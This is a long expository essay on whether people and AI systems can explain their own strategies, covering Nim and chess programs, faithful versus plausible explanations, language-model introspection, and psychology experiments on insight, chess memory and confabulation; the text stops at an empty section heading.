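# Can AI systems explain their own strategies? Self-report in human experts and learning machines

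## What it means to explain a strategy

Self-report is the account that a person or an AI system gives of its own reasons, methods or inner states. Psychologists have long asked how well people's self-reports match the processes that drive their behaviour. AI researchers now ask the same about language models, which write fluent answers to questions about themselves. This question is hardest to answer for skilled behaviour. A chess grandmaster may find the right move in seconds but struggle to explain how, and many programs that play better than any grandmaster cannot describe how they play at all.

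A strategy, also called a policy, is a rule that gives an action for every situation that can arise. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a chess strategy as "a process for choosing a move in any given position". One of his examples is to number the legal moves in some standard order and always play the first, which is a complete strategy even though it plays terribly. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, define a complete strategy as a mapping from board states to moves, and point out that any chess program has one implicitly, made up of the moves it would choose in every position. Human players have something similar, though theirs changes with practice and mood.

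A player can have a strategy without being able to state it. How well a player can state a strategy depends partly on the player and partly on the game, since some strategies have a short description and others may have none.

### A strategy that fits in a sentence, and one that does not

In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing objects from heaps, taking one or more objects from a single heap each turn. In the version mathematicians usually study, whoever takes the last object wins. Charles Bouton of Harvard published the complete theory in 1901.

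For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, we can write each number in binary, as a sum of fours, twos and ones, and count the 1s in each column.

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| How many 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The twos column holds an odd number of 1s and the other columns an even number. Writing 1 for an odd column and 0 for an even one gives the nim-sum, 010, which is binary for 2. If the nim-sum is not zero, the player about to move can force a win by making every column even. Here only the twos column needs to change. Flipping that digit in the heap of 3 turns 011 into 001, so the player takes two objects and leaves one. Flipping it in the heap of 4 or 5 would turn those heaps into 6 or 7, but players cannot add objects, so taking two from the heap of 3 is the only winning move.

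The method works because if every column is even, any move makes some column odd, since it changes exactly one heap and so at least one digit. If some column is odd, a player can always make every column even by finding the leftmost odd column, choosing a heap with a 1 in that column, and flipping that heap's digit in every odd column. The leftmost of those digits goes from 1 to 0, so the heap shrinks and the move is legal. A player who does this every turn leaves the opponent with only even columns, so the opponent's move always leaves an odd one. Taking the last object would leave every column even, so the opponent can never take it.

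The whole strategy is then to leave an even number of 1s in every binary column or, if that is impossible, to make any move. It covers any number of heaps of any size, and a person who has never played can follow it. By 1950, as Shannon noted, engineers had built a machine that played Nim perfectly.

Nobody knows such a sentence for chess, and Shannon thought nobody ever would, because of the "arbitrary and complicated nature of the rules". In principle one could work backwards from every possible ending. But a position typically offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and forty such pairs give 10^120 lines of play. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon also considered a "dictionary" listing the right move for each position, which he estimated would need about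 10^43 entries. In 2021 Tromp reached a higher estimate in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44* by drawing two million positions at random and working out, with other programmers' help, which of them could arise in a real game.

Programmers have built a table of correct moves for chess endings with at most seven pieces, including the kings. It takes up 18.4 terabytes. In one position, White can force mate in 549 moves if the players ignore the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Anyone can look up the correct move in the table, but it doesn't show why that move is correct.

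Human players use rules of thumb. A queen is worth about nine pawns and a rook five; an exposed king is a weakness until the endgame. Shannon warned that such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity" and that a counterexample probably exists for each of them. A chess program is a finite text and, in a strict sense, a full statement of its own strategy. A clerk could work out its moves by following the instructions by hand, though this would take many lifetimes. But the program is not a description short enough for a person to keep in mind and good enough to play well by. No one has shown whether such a description exists for top-level chess.

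### Four requests behind the word "why"

Someone who asks why a player or program made a move may want any of four things, and a good answer to one can be useless for another. They may want the cause, meaning what in the player's thinking or the program's calculation produced this move instead of another. They may want a justification, which is a reason to think the move is good regardless of how the player came to it. They may want to know how the player found the move, including the ideas tried and dropped on the way. Or they may want instruction, so that they can find such moves themselves.

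On 3 May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue played Black against the world champion Garry Kasparov. On its tenth move, it pushed the edge pawn beside its king one square forward (10...h6 in chess notation). IBM later released the machine's logs. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) printed the log entry for this move next to the grandmaster John Nunn's comments and a modern program's evaluation.

A reader can answer the causal question from the log about as well as anyone could wish. Deep Blue calculated to a certain depth, scored the positions it reached in hundredths of a pawn, and then repeated this one step deeper. In the log, the edge pawn push led at first, but its main rival, a push in the centre, overtook it at a depth of five single moves. The edge pawn push regained the lead at depth nine, by 19 to 11, and still led at depth eleven, when time ran out.

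None of this makes 10...h6 a good move. Nunn called it "worse than useless" because it slightly weakened the king's position, and he suggested 10...a5 to start play on the far side of the board. Komodo 8, a far stronger program than Deep Blue, also ranked 10...a5 higher but evaluated 10...h6 as perfectly playable. Whether the move was justified is therefore still open to argument, even though its cause is known. The log is nearly useless for teaching, because a student cannot apply "19 against 11" in the next game. A student can apply Nunn's advice to use a spare move for counterplay, but that advice contains no information about what happened inside the machine.

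### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of the behaviour. A plausible one sounds right to the listener, whether or not it is faithful. Deep Blue's 44th move in the same game, a rook move, illustrates the difference. According to *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, the move puzzled Kasparov, who attributed it to "superior intelligence". The page adds that the move allegedly came from a bug, in which the program could not settle on a move and fell back on a fail-safe. *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, in The Conversation, credits one of the machine's designers with the story that a glitch led the computer to play at random. The versions differ in detail, but in both, Kasparov's explanation was wrong, though reasonable given what he could see.

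People make the same kind of mistake about themselves. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives a reason for their behavior that they made up afterward and that did not cause it. Sincerity does not help researchers detect confabulation, so they need tests that do not depend on how convincing an account is.

One is the counterfactual test, in which an experimenter changes the supposed cause and checks whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Suppose a Nim player takes two objects from the heap of 3 in the example above. The player says, "I make the columns even," and a spectator says, "You always take two from the smallest heap." Both accounts fit the move. If the heap of 5 is replaced with a heap of 8, the column rule requires taking one object from the 8, while the spectator's rule still requires taking two from the 3. The player's next move can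 therefore rule out at least one of them. With a machine, experimenters can also alter the inner workings. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li (2024) wants the link between explanation and behaviour to hold in both directions. If developers train a medical model to give less weight to a user's guess at the diagnosis, its description of how it diagnoses should change too. If they train it to describe itself as ignoring such guesses, it should start to ignore them. Li grants that nobody may be able to guarantee this for every kind of change.

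Another test is whether the account helps somebody else. Cui and colleagues, who set out to put a chess program's strategy into words, judge a description by how much better a player does with it than without it. They chose this measure because a plausible-sounding description can omit the detail that decides the position. However, a useful account isn't necessarily faithful. A coach's rule of thumb may improve a beginner's results without resembling anything in the coach's own thinking, while the Deep Blue log is faithful but helps hardly anyone.

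Even an account that passes both tests may not come from self-knowledge. A spectator who watched enough games of Nim could work out the column rule and state it as well as the player does. Showing that the player is looking inward requires evidence of privileged access, an advantage in knowing one's own states that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. Li defines this for AI systems by comparing two models. The first has privileged access to itself if its self-descriptions match its behaviour and workings better than the second model's descriptions of it do, when the second has equal resources for training and answering and can see all of the first model's inputs and outputs. Without equal resources, the first model could do better just by running through some test cases, observing its own answers and reporting the pattern, which an outsider with the same resources could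 do just as well. Some researchers set stricter conditions for introspection in a machine.

### Neural networks and language models

A neural network performs a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Its input is a list of numbers that represent a board, a picture or a piece of text. The first layer has many small units. Each one multiplies the input numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, and the last layer produces the output. The numbers the layers compute along the way are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same after training.

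The network's weights start out more or less random, and training sets their values. The training program compares the network's output with a target, calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would bring the output closer, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this many times. No programmer chooses the individual values, and nobody can read the network's strategy from them the way one can read the rule for Nim.

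Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained such a network to play Nim. They followed the design of AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. On their smallest board, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the network outputs a probability for each of the 25 possible moves and a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. The program plays against itself, using these outputs to guide a search through future moves. After each game, it labels each position +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then shifts the estimates towards these labels and the move probabilities towards the moves that the search favoured.

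Because the nim-sum gives the right answer for every position, Zhou and Riis could check the network exactly. Its accuracy at identifying the winning side reached 90% with five heaps, passed 60% with six, and stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, with seven. A perfect strategy can be stated in one sentence, but the network did not find it, which Zhou and Riis attribute to the odd-or-even counting the rule requires. Changing a single heap can reverse who is winning, and a player who sees all but a small part of the board may still be unable to tell who is ahead, so the network has no partly correct ideas to improve on. Even the 90% is weak evidence that it had learned the rule, because the five-heap board has only 3,840 positions and a network can do well by remembering common ones. The failure comes from this way of training, not from networks in general. Queen Mary University of London's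 *NIM* describes a network that also sees the previous position and can learn how to restore the balance after the opponent's move.

None of the network's 26 outputs is a word. Training corrected its moves and estimates, and would have gone the same way whether the resulting strategy was easy or impossible to describe.

A language model is a neural network that produces words. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then train it further on answers that people rate highly or on tasks whose results a computer can check. If a user asks the model why it gave an answer, it will usually reply with a sensible reason. But its training text is full of people giving reasons,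 so it would tend to produce a plausible one whether or not that was how it reached the answer. Ordinary training includes no step that compares the model's account of itself with its activations and corrects the difference.

A model can still develop an ability without being trained for it. Li thinks a model has a natural advantage over outside observers because it has direct access to its own computations, and cites early experiments in which models detected inconsistencies in their internal states without special training. But Li doubts that ordinary training will produce the kinds of self-knowledge that involve locating which internal parts led to an answer, though Li is "happy to be proven wrong here."

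## Mathematicians and chess masters on where their ideas come from, since 1908

In *L’Invention Mathématique* (1908), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré described how he had discovered the Fuchsian functions almost thirty years earlier. These functions keep their values under certain families of transformations, much as a sine wave looks the same after a shift by one full period. Poincaré told his audience that they didn't need to follow the mathematics, because the circumstances of the discovery were what mattered to a psychologist.

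Poincaré had spent fifteen days trying to prove that Fuchsian functions could not exist, working an hour or two a day without success. One evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had shown that one class of these functions does exist. He took the next step deliberately, guided by an analogy with functions he already knew. Then he left his home in Caen for a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, it came to him that the transformations he had been using were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain, went on with a conversation, and checked the result when he got home. Two more ideas came to him in the same way after long work had stalled, one on a cliff walk and one in the street during his military service.

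Each time, Poincaré worked consciously on a problem and seemed to fail, took a break, suddenly had an idea, and then worked consciously again to check it and write it up. He thought both periods of work were essential. Inspiration came to him only after days of apparently wasted effort, and he sometimes felt just as certain of ideas that were wrong, especially those that came to him in bed, half asleep.

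Poincaré could only guess what happened during the break. He thought it more likely that the work had gone on unconsciously than that rest had refreshed his mind. He supposed that the unconscious blindly forms enormous numbers of combinations of ideas, and that only those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty reach awareness. He preferred this explanation to an unconscious self that chooses better than the conscious one, an idea he disliked. As evidence, he noted that when a sudden idea turned out to be false, it would nearly always have been elegant if true. Since no mind could form every possible combination, he thought conscious effort must select which ideas to set in motion. He compared ideas to atoms hooked to a wall. Conscious effort unhooks some that bear on the problem, and they keep colliding after the effort stops. He also observed that he never woke up with the result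 of a long calculation, only with a starting point for one.

Poincaré wrote that the rules for choosing good combinations "are felt rather than formulated", and he concluded that no machine could do this work, though he called his own views "very hypothetical". The AI-written proofs of 2026 contradict that conclusion, but they don't show whether a mathematician can state the rules.

Jacques Hadamard, another French mathematician, built on this lecture in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). He asked colleagues how they worked, and most of those he spoke to in America said they thought in vague images, with few words or algebraic signs. Einstein was among those who wrote to him. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks quote Einstein as saying elsewhere, "I very rarely think in words at all." MacTutor's *Jacques Hadamard's mathematician's mind* lists the stages of invention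 in Hadamard's book as preparation, incubation, illumination and verification. Peter Liljedahl, who studies mathematics education, points out that Hadamard borrowed this framework from general accounts of creativity and fitted Poincaré's ideas into it. The book is therefore only partly independent support for Poincaré.

Srinivasa Ramanujan is the extreme case. In January 1913, as a largely self-taught clerk in Madras, he sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy about a hundred formulas with almost no proofs. Hardy later wrote that Ramanujan reached his results by a mixture of argument, intuition and induction, "of which he was entirely unable to give any coherent account". Friends recalled that he credited a family goddess who came to him in dreams. Some of the missing derivations have more ordinary explanations. Paper was expensive, so Ramanujan worked on a slate and copied only the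 results into his notebooks, and he may have rubbed out the derivations. The book from which he had learned much of his mathematics also listed thousands of theorems with little or no proof. He was sometimes wrong, as with a formula for counting prime numbers that he sent to Hardy.

Anecdotes like these are decent evidence of how it felt to have an idea, but weak evidence of what produced it. If several mathematicians say that an idea arrived suddenly while they were thinking about something else, it probably felt that way. But Poincaré was in his fifties when he recalled these events from his twenties. People also remember an excursion on which an idea came to them, like his omnibus trip, better than the many on which none did, and nobody counted how often good ideas came at the desk.

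### Insight in the laboratory

Psychologists have tried to observe the same experience using small puzzles. One puzzle asks when a lake was half covered by water lilies that double in area every day and take 60 days to cover it. Many people start calculating before they see that the answer must be day 59. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, gave students puzzles of this kind and problems from an algebra textbook. Every 15 seconds, the students rated how close they felt to the solution on a scale from cold to hot. In the minute before a correct answer, the ratings rose gradually for the algebra problems but hardly rose for the puzzles until the answer came.

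Before starting, the students ranked the five problems in each set by how likely they were to solve them. Their rankings predicted their successes moderately well in algebra, with a correlation of 0.40, but the correlation for the insight puzzles was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. They expected to solve 59% of those puzzles and solved 34%. Ranking the puzzles by how many students solved them predicted each student's successes far better than the student's own ranking did, with a correlation of 0.77. Metcalfe and Wiebe concluded that the idea of privileged access was "overwhelmingly wrong in this experiment". However, they tested predictions and did not ask the students how they had found their answers. They also had to drop 25 of the 73 students from this analysis, mostly because those students had solved no problem of one kind.

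In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, the warmth ratings rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale for 78% of the puzzles people solved. The ratings rose more steadily when people were heading for a wrong answer.

Warmth ratings do not always stay flat before an insight. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, showed 51 people 32 short films of magic tricks and asked them to work out how the tricks were done. Warmth ratings did not differ between insight and noninsight solutions. People were more confident in their insights, but their confidence predicted whether they were right less well than it did for noninsight solutions. They were also more likely to repeat a wrong solution in a later test if it had come by insight. Ormerod and Ross, in *Modelling Insight as a Creative Domain*, complain that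 research has shifted towards the feeling of insight and neglected how people solve the problems.

Some experiments do give evidence about the process, because the experimenter supplies part of the cause. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging strings that were too far apart to reach at once. People suddenly found the solution shortly after he gave a hint, but they said they had not noticed the hint. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) collect later experiments in which researchers flashed a solution too briefly for anyone to notice it. This led to more insights, and in some cases people solved five times as many problems. The solvers could not have mentioned the flash in an honest account of their reasoning. Experiments since 1977 have found that people also miss causes of their everyday judgements, and often give a false reason instead.

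Brain recordings can time the moment of insight more finely than a mark every 15 seconds. In 2004 Mark Jung-Beeman, John Kounios and colleagues gave people three words, such as pine, crab and sauce, and asked for one word that combines with all of them (apple). People pressed a button when they had the answer and said whether it had come by insight. When it had, electrodes picked up a burst of fast activity above the right ear about a third of a second before the button press. There was no such burst when people reached the answer step by step. The recordings suggest that the suddenness is more than a trick of memory. But the researchers relied on the solvers to say which answers were insights, and the signal doesn't show how the brain found the word.

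It also doesn't cover the hours or days that Poincaré's theory is meant to explain. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod pooled 117 studies in 2009 and found that taking a break from a problem had a modest benefit on average. Unconscious work would explain this, but so would rest, forgetting a wrong approach, or a chance clue from the surroundings. People may also return to the problem for a few seconds at a time and not remember doing so. Poincaré's account of the omnibus is compatible with nearly all of these explanations, and the only evidence against the last is his memory of not having thought about mathematics.

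### What a chess master sees in five seconds

Poincaré thought he would make a poor chess player because he would notice the danger in a move, consider several others, and then play the first one, having forgotten the danger. Like many people, he assumed that chess depends on an unusually strong memory for combinations of moves.

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot looked for such differences in the 1940s by asking players to think aloud. He found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead. They were better at thinking of the right moves to consider, while weaker players spent much of their time on the consequences of bad ones. De Groot judged that the former world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Masters could also look at a position from an unfamiliar game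 for five seconds and then reconstruct it from memory almost without error.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player (Class A) and a beginner. They used positions from real games, with about 25 pieces, and others with the same pieces scattered at random. The table gives the average number of pieces each player put on the right square after one five-second look. The figures for random boards are readings from their graph.

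| Position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a real game | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Random | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

De Groot's masters had placed 23 or 24 pieces correctly. Chase and Simon attributed the difference to their own choice of positions, some of which came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine quieter positions from a puzzle book, their master placed 81% of the pieces correctly. He recognised four of these positions from games he knew, but scored hardly any better on them.

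The master's advantage vanished on random boards, so it could not come from a better general memory. Chase and Simon proposed that everyone can hold only a handful of items in mind at once, but that a master's items are bigger. They timed the players as they put the pieces down and treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between two items, which they called chunks. Most of the master's chunks were familiar groups, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king behind its pawns. His first chunk in a middle-game position held 3.8 pieces on average, against 2.4 for the beginner. The theory also predicted that everyone would recall about the same number of chunks, but the master recalled 7.7 per position and the beginner 5.3. The master may have linked the chunks into larger structures, or filled gaps by working out where pieces usually stand.

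Stronger chess players remember even random boards slightly better than weaker ones, although textbooks said otherwise for decades. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest on random boards in all but one, Chase and Simon's own. The difference is small. On the Elo scale of playing strength, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the weaker player. A lead of that size goes with recalling about one more piece from a random board and five more from a real one. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found the same pattern in fields such as music and programming. Experts did better on scrambled material in 49 of 55 experiments, and the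 correlation between skill and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results.

The correction supports the theory. Shuffling the pieces destroys a position's overall plan, but a few small familiar groups will still turn up by chance, and a player who knows more groups will spot more of them. Theories in which experts rely only on broad concepts, or take in the whole board at once, do not explain why experts keep any advantage when the pieces are shuffled.

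The usual estimate is that a master has stored about 50,000 such patterns, comparable to the number of words a college-educated person knows. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this much too high, because one pattern might serve for both colours and for several parts of the board. In *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, also from 1996, Gobet and Simon tested his objection with a program that stored groups of pieces, together with their exact squares, from thousands of grandmaster positions. When the program tried to recall new positions, it got 65% of the pieces right in ordinary positions and 53% when the board was flipped left to right. Flipping keeps every attack and defence but puts the pieces on unusual squares. Human players also did worse on flipped boards, which should not have happened if they had stored only the relations between pieces.

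### A move without steps

All of this evidence is about memory, and a player can remember a position without knowing what to do in it. According to the theory, a player who recognizes a pattern also recalls what it means and which moves tend to work there. Chase and Simon wrote that practice replaces slow, conscious deduction with fast perception, and that masters are right to say they "see" the move. De Groot's finding that masters start from better moves fits this theory well, though the memory test does not directly show that recognizing a pattern brings moves to mind.

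Masters still calculate the consequences of the moves that occur to them, and they can describe this calculation aloud. But if someone asks why a particular move came to mind, there may be no sequence of steps to describe. The player looked at the board, and the position matched a stored pattern that brought the move to mind. Any reasoning linking the pattern to the move may have happened years earlier, over dozens of games, or in the head of whoever wrote the book the player learned it from. A master can look at the position again and work out a good reason for the move, but that is a justification made afterward.

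Poincaré's inability to say how his idea came to him at the omnibus would have a different explanation from the chess master's. On his theory, he had unconsciously formed and discarded a great many combinations of ideas. Someone better able to observe unconscious thought could have reported those steps, and Poincaré thought he had partly observed them himself on the night of the black coffee. The same ability would be little help to the chess master, because it would reveal only a pattern and a move.

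### Whether some knowledge cannot be put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, described solving a problem as crossing a "logical gap" by a leap of illumination, in a passage of *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that Metcalfe and Wiebe quote. In 1966 he summed up his view of skill in the sentence "we can know more than we can tell". He called the part that people cannot tell tacit knowledge. Nobody disputes that experts often can't describe what they do, but Polanyi made the stronger claim that no one can put some of this knowledge into words, because following any explicit rule takes skills that the rule does not contain.

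A large part of the skill of sexing day-old chicks can be explained in a few lines of text, although experts had difficulty explaining it. Professionals sort about a thousand chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, glancing at each for less than half a second, and the trade held that this took years of practice to learn. In 1987 Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar asked an experienced sexer about the work and studied photographs of the chicks. They found that much of the skill lies in judging whether one small structure bulges outwards or is flat or hollow. People with no experience did little better than chance on a set of 18 photographs, which included rare and difficult cases. After brief instruction on where to look and which shape to look for, they did about as well as a group of professionals on the same pictures. They would still have needed practice to sort live chicks at a professional's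 speed, but the experts' difficulty in explaining the skill had been poor evidence that no explanation existed.

Chess patterns can also be written down. Gobet and Simon's program stores up to 70,000 of them, each as an explicit list of pieces and squares, and its errors resemble those of human players. But the program only recalls positions and does not choose moves, and a person who read the list would not become a master.

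Polanyi could reply that the beginners with the photographs still had to see for themselves whether a shape bulged. But the rule for Nim is likewise useless to someone who cannot recognise an odd number. If every instruction leaves something unsaid in this way, the claim does not distinguish expert skill from any other kind. His example of riding a bicycle is harder to answer. Cyclists keep their balance by steering into a fall, and Polanyi gave a formula in which the curvature of the turn, for a given lean, is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this. Engineers can use such formulas to build a machine that balances, but memorising one will not stop a child from falling off.

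## Experiments on whether people know why they act, since 1977

Polanyi held that people know more than they can tell. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, social psychologists at the University of Michigan, added that people sometimes report more than they can know. Researchers in their field routinely asked people why they had married, chosen an occupation or preferred a detergent, and Nisbett and Wilson argued that the answers were poor evidence of the causes.

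Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know the products of their thinking, such as an answer, a preference or a decision, but held that people cannot observe the process behind them. Most people can give their mother's maiden name at once but cannot say how they retrieved it. They can much more easily give a reason for enjoying a party, such as liking the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that nobody needs to look inward to give this answer. A person could instead consider why people in general enjoy parties, choose a plausible cause, and quickly check that nobody they strongly disliked was there.

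Such an answer will often be true, but for the same reason that a stranger's guess would be. Nisbett and Wilson therefore predicted that people would name the wrong cause when the real one seemed implausible, and that outsiders who knew only the circumstances would explain the behaviour about as well as the person did.

### Strings, stockings and a job applicant

Their best case from earlier research was Maier's problem of tying together two hanging strings. The room also contained poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. People soon found three solutions, such as lengthening one string with an extension cord, and each time Maier asked for another. Most could not find the last solution on their own, which was to tie a weight to one string, swing it like a pendulum, and catch it while holding the other. After some minutes Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set one string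 in motion. People then typically found the answer within 45 seconds.

When Maier asked people how they had got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving string, and even their reports are doubtful. Maier had first shown some people a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he knew from other trials was useless. Everyone in this group credited the useless hint and denied that the moving string had helped. A weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a moving string does, so it seems a more plausible cause.

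In one experiment of their own, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice, usually with a worried glance. The researchers found this effect by accident while trying to influence people with the smell of the garments.

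In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

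People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. The researchers gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the scene's impact, and those who had not read it expected it would have.

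Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows tested the prediction about outsiders most directly. They gave women a long file on an applicant for a counselling job and varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee during the interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. The researchers measured the true effects by comparing groups that had read different versions. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such facts would influence their own ratings. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

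| Rating | Readers' reports with observers' guesses | Readers' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that a good academic record should count, but the observers were just as accurate, at 0.98. For the other ratings, the readers' reports were close to worthless, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson therefore saw no evidence of privileged access, even in the accurate reports. The readers did no better than the observers, which is striking because the readers had far more information.

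### What a wrong answer leaves open

Each of these experiments tested one cause that the researchers varied. If 10% of students name Tide without learning the word pair and 20% name it after learning the pair, about half of those who named it after learning the pair would have named it anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may be the right explanation. The experimenters could show that the students as a group underrated the effect of the word pair, but not which students were wrong.

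Nisbett and Wilson granted that people may often have been right to think that something else mattered more, that some may have denied a cause to avoid looking foolish, and that the experiments could not show that people are never accurate. They claimed that whatever access people have to their own thinking is not enough to let them answer questions about causes reliably, even seconds after the event. Nisbett and Wilson were themselves no better at predicting what would influence people. Most of the things they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected to be irrelevant had an effect.

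A person who names the wrong cause of a decision may still know what they were attending to, what they intended and which options they considered. Nisbett and Wilson called this access to content and thought people mistake it for access to the process. Content and process are hard to separate. For example, a shopper who remembers comparing the weave of two pairs of stockings was aware of the comparison, which was also a step in the decision.

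Adair and Spinner objected in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively and had not ruled out that people were responding to what they thought the experimenter wanted. They also considered the comparison with observers confounded. Agreement between the two groups does not show that they reached their answers the same way. A reader might remember being impressed by the applicant's academic record, while an observer guesses that anyone would be. Each correlation in the table also comes from only five averages, one for each fact in the file, and averages can hide individual readers who knew what had influenced them. Critics who reanalysed these data soon afterwards concluded that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

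### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who had himself worked on the chess memory experiments, argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that psychologists were lumping together very different kinds of report. They proposed treating what people say as data, like eye movements or reaction times. A theory should explain how people came to say those words, without assuming that the words describe the mind accurately.

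In Ericsson and Simon's theory, a person attends to a small amount of information at any moment and holds it in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem says this information as it comes up, first translating it into words if it is an image. They held that neither speaking nor translating disturbs the thinking, because the person reports only what they were attending to anyway.

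When experimenters ask people why they did something, they often want information that the person never attended to, so the person has to infer an answer. Delay makes this worse, because memories of the individual steps fade. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" after dozens of trials also makes it worse, because people can answer only by piecing together what they still remember. Practice has a similar effect, because people may stop attending to a step they have repeated many times.

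Ericsson and Simon therefore trusted specific reports more than general ones. Someone who merely agrees that they broke a problem into smaller goals could be guessing. But if they immediately name a particular goal that fits both the problem and the other evidence of how they worked, it is hard to explain how they could do so without remembering it.

This theory accounts for many of Nisbett and Wilson's results. Both sides thought that people who explain themselves afterwards are often making inferences. Ericsson and Simon blamed the questions and believed better ones would get better answers. But people thinking aloud can report only what reaches their attention. A chess master could report which moves he considered, but not why they came to mind.

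### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Few new experiments of this kind followed the dispute. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. Their group at Lund University in Sweden had just introduced a method that could detect when an individual gave a false reason.

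*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and on some rounds the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

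Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) when they happened. After the experiment, the researchers asked increasingly direct questions, revealed the trick, and let anyone who then reported a suspicion pick out the photographs that might have been swapped. Including these late detections, participants caught at most 26% of the swaps. They caught more when they could look for as long as they liked, but they did no better when the two photographs in a pair looked quite different than when they looked similar.

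People who had not noticed a swap usually explained the choice without hesitation. Some named features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair after they had chosen a blonde woman. A few gave a reason that fitted only the woman they had originally chosen, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Other reasons, such as a nice face, could apply to either woman. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest.

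Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a trick if someone had tried it on them. The group later found a similar effect when shoppers tasted jam or smelled tea. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

These experiments are good evidence of confabulation, because someone who chose a blonde woman cannot have chosen her for her dark hair. They are weaker evidence about ordinary explanations. Johansson and colleagues mention the radical possibility that people also invent their reasons when nobody has swapped the photographs, but the experiment cannot test this. A participant holding the wrong photograph may be honestly describing what is attractive about it. They would be wrong about their earlier choice, but this would not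 show that they were unaware of their reasons when they made it.

### Another look at the stockings

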